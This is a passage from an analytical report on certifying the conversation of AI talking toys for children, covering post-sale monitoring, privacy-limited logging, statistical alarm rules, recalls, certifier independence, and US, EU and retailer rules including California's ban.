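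The draft requires the maker to collect information from users, logs, authorities and complaints from the day a product goes on sale until nobody uses it any more. It is often written for products with a "deployer", such as a hospital or an employer, that runs the AI system and can report problems. The definition excludes people who use a system for personal purposes, so a family with a talking bear is not a deployer, and the maker has to arrange all of the monitoring itself.

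### Logging what children say

Monitoring is easiest if the maker keeps everything, but privacy law limits what it may collect and keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers indefinitely and had not properly honoured parents' deletion requests.

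A company might misuse the recordings or fail to secure them. In 2017 a security researcher revealed that the maker of CloudPets, a line of soft toys that passed messages between children and relatives, had left more than two million voice recordings exposed online. Conversations with a bear could reveal more than those messages, since they include the child's fears, the family's arguments and the names of friends whose parents never consented.

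Consent doesn't fully solve this. A parent who lets the bear store conversations so it can remember a birthday has not necessarily agreed to let strangers at a testing company read them. If the girl has told the bear about her uncle, a reviewer may be the first adult to find out. The certifier would need a plan for that before reading any transcripts, including whom to tell when the suspected abuser might be the parent who holds the account.

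Logging events instead of speech would remove part of the conflict. The AI Act's duty to keep logs doesn't obviously require recording the child's words. An entry could contain the time, the software version, the length of the conversation and the name of any filter that blocked a reply. An investigator could then see, for example, that the "fire" filter had stopped working after a software update, without knowing what any child had said.

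Screening goes further. A small program in the bear, or in the parent's phone, could check each reply against the safety rules, send the maker a count of suspected breaches and keep the words at home. Such a program would be a poor judge, but a count can reveal a change even when most of the flags are false. Take the judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations:

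| True failure rate | Failures flagged per day | Good conversations flagged per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 180 | 999 | 1,179 |
| 0.2% | 360 | 998 | 1,358 |

Chance would typically move the daily total by about 34, so an increase of 179 would stand out within a day. It would not prove that the bear had become more dangerous, because an update that made its replies wordier might also produce more false flags. Someone would have to read conversations to find out, and these could be test conversations. A cheap chip may be unable to run even a modest judge, in which case the server would have to screen the text and delete it straight afterwards.

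Synthetic test accounts don't use any children's data. The certifier sets up shop-bought bears for imaginary families, and simulated children talk to them every day through the same service that customers use. This catches changes to the model, the filter and the instructions. But the accounts cover only the subjects that the certifier thinks of, and a maker could learn to recognise a test account that brings up poison at the same time every day. Most of the test conversations should therefore be about ordinary subjects, such as dinosaurs.

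A panel of volunteers could fill some of the gap. A thousand families who agreed to let reviewers read their transcripts, with names removed and everything deleted after a month, would supply 60,000 conversations in that month. These families might be more careful than others, and their children might behave differently if they knew about the review. Still, the transcripts would show whether the simulated children were asking the right questions.

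### Raising an alarm without crying wolf

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that a device passes by chance. If a test is run every week and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Suppose the test accounts hold 3,000 conversations a week, which takes ten bears about a day, and people confirm each suspected failure. A good bear that fails in one conversation in 10,000 will average 0.3 failures a week. If the certifier raised an alarm in any week with two or more failures, this bear would have an 86% chance of setting off an alarm within a year.

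A running score works better. Each week the certifier adds the number of failures to the old score and subtracts 1, but never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + failures − 1).

The rule raises an alarm when the score reaches 3. Four weeks with 2, 0, 3 and 2 failures would give scores of 1, 0, 2 and 3, so the alarm would come in the fourth week. This kind of rule is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories still use it to detect when a machine has drifted.

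If failures are independent, the good bear sets off a false alarm about once every 30 years on average. If an update raises its failure rate to the 0.1% limit, the alarm comes after about two weeks. At 0.3%, it has a 98% chance of coming in the first week. The rule works this way because several bad weeks in a row add up, while an isolated one has little effect. False alarms would be more common if failures came in clusters, perhaps because one badly handled scenario appears ten times, so the certifier should count a repeated scenario only once.

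A certifier that watched 200 such products would still get about seven false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger test, not suspension of the certificate. One suitable test is the plan with 7,752 conversations that allows three failures. Ten bears could finish it in under three days.

This rule deals with gradual or moderate changes. For the worst failures, one confirmed case should be enough to require action. The draft of EN 18286 allows both approaches. Under it, makers must define in advance what counts as a breach, which can include single events, groups of events over a period and shifts over time. A toy standard could specify these breaches, so that a single answer that helped a child find a gun would require action the same day, while an increase in bad answers about plastic bags would be assessed using the score.

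### Suspension, update, shutdown and recall

When the larger test confirms a problem, someone has to do something about the 100,000 bears already in homes:

| Step | Effect on bears in homes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the certificate | None, so the bears keep talking | Stops new sales only if the law or the shops insist on a certificate |
| Force an update | The bear gets the new software or an earlier version | The repair may fail or cause a new fault, and bears that are offline miss it |
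| Switch off conversation remotely | The bear stops talking or only plays recorded stories | Children lose a companion without warning |
| Recall the toy | Families return the bear, usually for a refund | Many owners never respond, and some have given the bear away |

For a server-based bear, switching off the conversation is the fastest way to end the danger. If the model is stored in a bear that never goes online, only a recall will work. Suspending the certificate protects only future buyers, so the standard should require one of the other steps along with it.

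A shutdown can hurt children too. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its robot companion for children, would soon stop working. Parents who had paid about $800 had to explain this to children who regarded the robot as a friend. A maker could prepare a short, calm goodbye in advance and give parents a day's notice unless the fault was urgent. Ideally, the laboratory would test the goodbye as well.

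Families also need to be told about faults. The draft requires a maker that finds a problem to inform authorities, notified bodies, importers, distributors and deployers, as applicable, of the fault and any correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall, but it doesn't require the maker to inform parents. General EU product safety law requires companies to contact affected consumers about a recall or safety warning, but a maker that quietly repaired its filter might not regard the repair as either. If the bear had told a child that the garden berries were safe, her parents would still need to know after the repair, because updating the bear wouldn't change what she believes.

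### What car regulators already do

Regulators of self-driving cars have accepted that tests before sale are not enough. UN guidance on assessing automated driving combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and with monitoring of vehicles in use. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require the manufacturer to report safety-relevant events after approval. The tests cover selected situations, the audit covers how the company deals with the rest, and the reports show what the tests and audit missed. A scheme for talking toys could use the same combination.

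Cars are easier to monitor because a crash causes damage at a particular time and place, usually with a recording and often with a witness. A bad answer about berries is recorded only if the bear keeps a log, and the harm may come an hour later in the garden, with no visible link to the toy. Monitoring cars on public roads also raises fewer privacy problems than using a microphone in a child's bedroom. The synthetic accounts therefore matter more for the bear than their equivalent would for a car.

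Even with cars, a regulator that depends on the company's own reports can be misled. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It later admitted filing a report with federal investigators that left out the dragging. The authorities had other ways to learn the truth because the crash happened on a public street. If a toy maker left the worst part of an incident out of its report, only the child might know, so a certifier needs its own toys and test accounts.

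## Who would issue the certificate, and whether sales should wait for it

As of early December 2026, no organization appears to certify a toy's conversation against a published standard. In the EU, notified bodies would do this work, and UL Solutions already certifies some AI products under UL 3115. Neither has published a test for what a toy says to a child. Lawmakers and shops have started deciding for themselves whether talking toys can stay on sale.

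### What a certifier would need

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organizations that certify products, deals largely with independence and competence. A certifier may not make or sell the products it certifies, or advise their makers on how to pass. Someone who took no part in the testing must decide whether to certify the product. The certifier must also have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities, and must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid.

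Accreditation is a check on the certifier. An accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures, watches its staff at work and can withdraw its approval. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which may not compete with the certifiers it assesses. Accreditation covers a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to test seams and batteries can't claim to be accredited to test conversation. For conversation, the accreditation body would also have to assess a test method that the certifier had devised.

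A certifier for the bear would need staff from professions that rarely work together. A child development specialist might notice that a five-year-old will remember the strawberries in an answer and forget the warning, and an engineer might notice that all the failures came from one version of the filter. A toy laboratory could hire an outside firm to test the model, as ISO/IEC 17065 allows, but the laboratory would remain responsible for the results and need someone able to judge the firm's work.

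The certifier would also need access to the full configuration, including the parts the model provider controls. If it saw only what the maker chose to show, it might certify a demonstration rather than the toy as sold. The toy maker and the provider would both have to agree to this access in a contract, and a careful certifier would turn down the job if either refused.

Laboratories check one another's work through comparison exercises, in which an organizer sends each of them the same sample. For the bear, the organizer could send every laboratory the same transcripts, to compare their judges, and the same frozen bear, to compare their whole method. The bear would have to be one that fails often. If it failed in 0.1% of conversations and each laboratory held 3,000, one might find a single failure and another six by chance. If it failed in 5%, each laboratory should find about 150, and a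 gap of more than about 33 between two of them would suggest that they were working differently.

### When the maker pays

Makers usually choose their certifier and pay its fees, so a certifier that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. This can affect results even without bribery, because assessing conversation leaves room for judgement at every stage. A certifier could help a customer by choosing an easier operational profile or passing ambiguous answers.

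The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. These auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. This cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

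A scheme for toys could copy this. Makers would pay into a fund, the scheme's operator would assign the laboratory, and a second laboratory would re-read some of the transcripts. This second check would be easier than in Gujarat because a transcript doesn't change, whereas a factory's emissions may differ the next day.

Existing arrangements are weaker. American law lets a maker use a laboratory it owns if the regulator accepts the safeguards between the two. For ordinary toy tests, Amazon tells sellers to pick a testing firm from its approved list, accept the firm's quote and send samples or existing documents. According to Ammy_Amazon, a staff account on the company's European seller forum, such independent verification has replaced documents uploaded by sellers since September 2025. The change makes forgery harder, but the seller still chooses the firm.

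### What the courts decided about breast implants

TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and never discovered the industrial silicone in its breast implants. By the time French health inspectors found it in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that unannounced visits and checks of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers have no general duty to do either, but that their work is meant to protect patients. It left compensation to national law.

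The patient lost her case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year. In 2020 the same court ruled in another case over the implants that a certifier can, in principle, owe compensation if it neglects its duties. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it.

A standard for talking toys should spell out the certifier's duties, because courts may not add any that the rules leave out. The certifier could use invoices to check whether the toys run on the certified model. If a company's talking bears hold 200,000 conversations a day and the certified model's provider bills the company for only 20,000, the certifier should ask which model is handling the rest.

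### Who decides in the United States

American law already requires independent laboratory tests for most children's products, and the toy standard ASTM F963 is mandatory. According to a CPSC guide, the standard covers toxic metals, batteries, magnets, cords, sharp points and dozens of other physical, chemical and electrical hazards. It has requirements to prevent hearing damage from toys that make sounds, but none for what a toy says. Independent laboratories also don't have to check labels, including age grading, even though the online listing for a talking toy often gives conflicting ages.

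A maker must have a toy retested after a material change, but only if the change could affect compliance with an existing safety rule. Replacing a toy bear's language model would not normally require retesting.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't plan to fill this gap. Senator Klobuchar's office published a request for the agency to protect children from AI products in *Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. The agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, declined in February 2026 to extend its work to psychological harm, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026). Three days later, he told toy makers that the agency "is not a content regulator" in a speech, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026). He also excluded physical harm unless a product's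 "physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused it.

A poisoning by berries doesn't clearly fit that description. Talking is arguably how the bear operates, but the girl picked the berries herself. Feldman added that the agency's data had shown no injuries from AI in toys. This is some evidence against widespread physical harm, but the data could miss injuries that follow from a toy's advice, because a hospital recording a burn is more likely to note the matches than the bear that explained how to light them.

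Feldman wants industry to develop standards through the committee responsible for ASTM F963, a standard whose updates become mandatory. In theory, that committee could write a rule about conversation and the agency would have to enforce it. But Feldman asked for standards consistent with the agency's reading of its powers, and that reading would probably exclude rules about attachment or fear. In the same speech, Feldman said the agency was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had falsified test reports, so it does at least police the laboratories it relies on.

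States are starting to set their own audit rules. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California now requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Auditors who do this work may gain some of the skills a toy certifier needs. A Maryland bill would require makers to assess their own toys before sale and a panel in the attorney general's office to carry out independent audits, though Crowell & Moring thought it might not pass. A public panel would prevent makers from choosing their own auditor, but the state would have to find people with the right skills.

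### What Amazon's approval involves

Amazon has more immediate influence than any of these bodies. In early December 2026 it began removing AI toys from its store and requiring brands to get approval before selling more. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) outlines the requirements: an experience suitable for children, compliance with privacy laws, parental consent where the law requires it, and parental control over a child's activity and data. *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (TechSpot, 2026) also lists content filtering and a way for parents to delete the data.

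An inspector could confirm most of these without talking to the toy. It would be harder to judge whether the experience is "suitable", and Amazon has not published a test or pass mark for that. TechSpot reports that Amazon now groups AI toys with life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers, which require extra screening. Depending on the product, sellers in that group can qualify through independent tests, continuing tests or extra liability insurance. If insurance alone were enough for a toy, Amazon could approve it without evidence that anyone had tried to prevent injuries, provided someone could pay for them.

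Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements, which it didn't describe. Retailers can hide a toy from millions of customers within days, but their rules apply only to their own websites, and retailers can change those rules without consulting anyone. Amazon's removals applied only to the United States and Canada, according to *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026), a press release from the campaign group Fairplay, while eBay announced a worldwide removal. Fairplay wants Amazon to publish its approval process and develop it with experts. An advocate quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) objects to letting corporations make these decisions at all.

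### The case for waiting

In *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, Verghese (2026) describes a letter in which more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s. They argue that toys should be shown to be safe before children get them, "not withdrawn one at a time after harm is found". They also point out that a company can change a toy's AI remotely at any time. Mortimer reports that 52 MPs and peers in Britain want the toys off sale until they are proven safe.

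The argument for delaying sales until certification is strongest for toys for small children. They can't judge the risk, nobody has measured the long-term effects, and a child who waits a few years for a talking toy loses fairly little. If the toys do affect how children form relationships, researchers might not find out until millions have grown up with them.

California has chosen to wait. Its law bans making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban starts on 1 January 2027 (Giella) and expires on 1 January 2031. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban takes effect. New York's ban starts in February 2027, lasts five years and applies to toys for children aged 12 and under (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be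 banned in NY*, 2026).

The California law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition addresses attachment more than dangerous advice. A toy bear that forgot every conversation might fall outside it and still tell a child where to find the knives. The law also exempts voice-assistant speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so it would not apply if a five-year-old asked one of them the same question.

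The bigger weakness is that the ban ends on a fixed date, regardless of whether toys have passed any tests. A toy that passed every test in 2028 would still be illegal in California, and an untested one could go back on sale in 2031 if lawmakers did nothing. The law's sponsor, State Senator Steve Padilla, said in a statement quoted by Giella that the pause would allow time to get the protections right, but the section that imposes the ban doesn't require anyone to use the time that way.

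### The case against a ban

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), a comment to the legislature from a free-market think tank, makes the main objection to the ban. It argues that the ban treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with neither, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. It notes that California's other toy rules set limits for particular hazards instead of banning whole categories. It expects that in 2031 lawmakers will be no closer to a workable standard and the industry will have had less investment. It also worried that the law would cover educational tools, though it was commenting on a version that applied up to age 18.

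Recent history partly supports this. Kumma and Miko 3 both behaved better in PIRG's 2026 tests than in its 2025 tests, while their makers could still hope to sell them. Miko told Giella that PIRG had said its safeguards were the most consistent. Fairplay nevertheless lists Miko among the brands that Amazon removed, so doing better than its competitors didn't keep the company on the site.

But the improvements followed embarrassing publicity, and the panda and the bunny reached families during the same period. Competition rewards safety only if parents can tell which toy is safer, and currently they can't. Makers still have an incentive to improve toys for the places that allow them. The objection would be much stronger if every country banned the toys, or if bans had no end date.

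Read literally, the ban on manufacture makes no exception for toys meant for research, so a Californian company might be unable to build the toys that researchers would need to study before 2031.

### Imperfect certificates and what parents would make of them

Regulators could certify toys now with the tests available, as a middle course between a ban and an open market. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sees a role for new standards. It also sells certification, so it has useful experience and a commercial interest.

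Imperfect tests could still do a lot of good because toys differ so much. Suppose shops sell 100 models that children use equally often. Twenty of them give dangerous answers in 5% of conversations, and the other 80 in 0.05%, for an average of 1.04%. The short test, which requires 299 conversations without a failure, would almost certainly reject all 20 bad models. It would also reject about 11 of the good ones by chance. The average among the remaining toys would be 0.05%, about a twentieth of the original average. Testing each model would take roughly 25 hours of conversation.

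The usual objection to a mark is that it reassures parents more than the evidence justifies. For dangerous answers, that seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit, since children would have to use the toys about 20 times as much to hear as many as they would without the test. The objection is much stronger for harms that the test doesn't measure. If a mark doubled the number of children with talking toys, and the toys did make children dependent, the mark would double that harm because the test does nothing to reduce it.

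Parents may also misunderstand what a mark covers. When Miko defended its safety to Giella, it mentioned that it was "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". COPPA is the American law on children's online privacy, so that certification is poor evidence of what the robot says about matches, but a parent who sees the word "safe" on a seal could easily think it covers conversation too.

A lenient mark can even attract the worst sellers, because they have the most to gain from looking trustworthy. In a 2011 study, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman relied on another company's ratings to decide which sites were untrustworthy, and toys may differ from websites. But a scheme that let makers choose their tests and laboratory would give bad makers the same opportunity.

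### What each side would accept as proof

The two camps disagree less about the existing tests than about which harms a maker has to rule out:

| Position | Evidence it asks for | Could a laboratory provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition against sales | Independent tests covering physical, privacy, psychological and developmental harm | Partly, because developmental harm takes long studies |
| Reason Foundation | Compliance with standards for specific hazards | Yes, once a committee writes them |
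| American product safety agency | Credible risk of physical injury | Partly, but the link from an answer to an injury is hard to show |
| Supporters of certification now | Fewer dangerous answers from certified toys than from others | Yes |
| California's ban | None before 2031 | No |

Some campaigners may not accept any proof that the toys are safe. The coalition's letter asks for a suspension until tests show that they are, but Verghese quotes Rachel Franz of Fairplay, which co-led the campaign, as saying that "there is no place for AI toys in children's lives". That objection is about what childhood should be like, so a low failure rate wouldn't answer it. R.J. Cross of PIRG is more open. TechSpot reports that Cross, while praising Amazon's decision, said there was no consensus yet on how, "or if", AI should be part of children's lives.

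Those who would accept evidence still need a study of child development. Researchers could give a talking toy to 200 families chosen at random and an ordinary toy to another 200, then compare the children after a year. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four points on a scale like that of an IQ test. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference, they would need about 3,500 children in each group. No study can rule out every effect, so the coalition would have to say how large an effect this one must rule out.

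An ethics committee should not approve that study if the toy might tell children where to find matches. The researchers would need a toy with a frozen model that had already passed tests for dangerous answers. Pausing sales until the evidence is in would therefore require much the same laboratory tests as issuing a certificate now. It seems reasonable to keep toys for young children off general sale during that work, provided a toy that passes can return before a fixed date. The case for waiting is weaker for older children and adults, who can better judge a bad answer and for whom conversation with a device may replace less.
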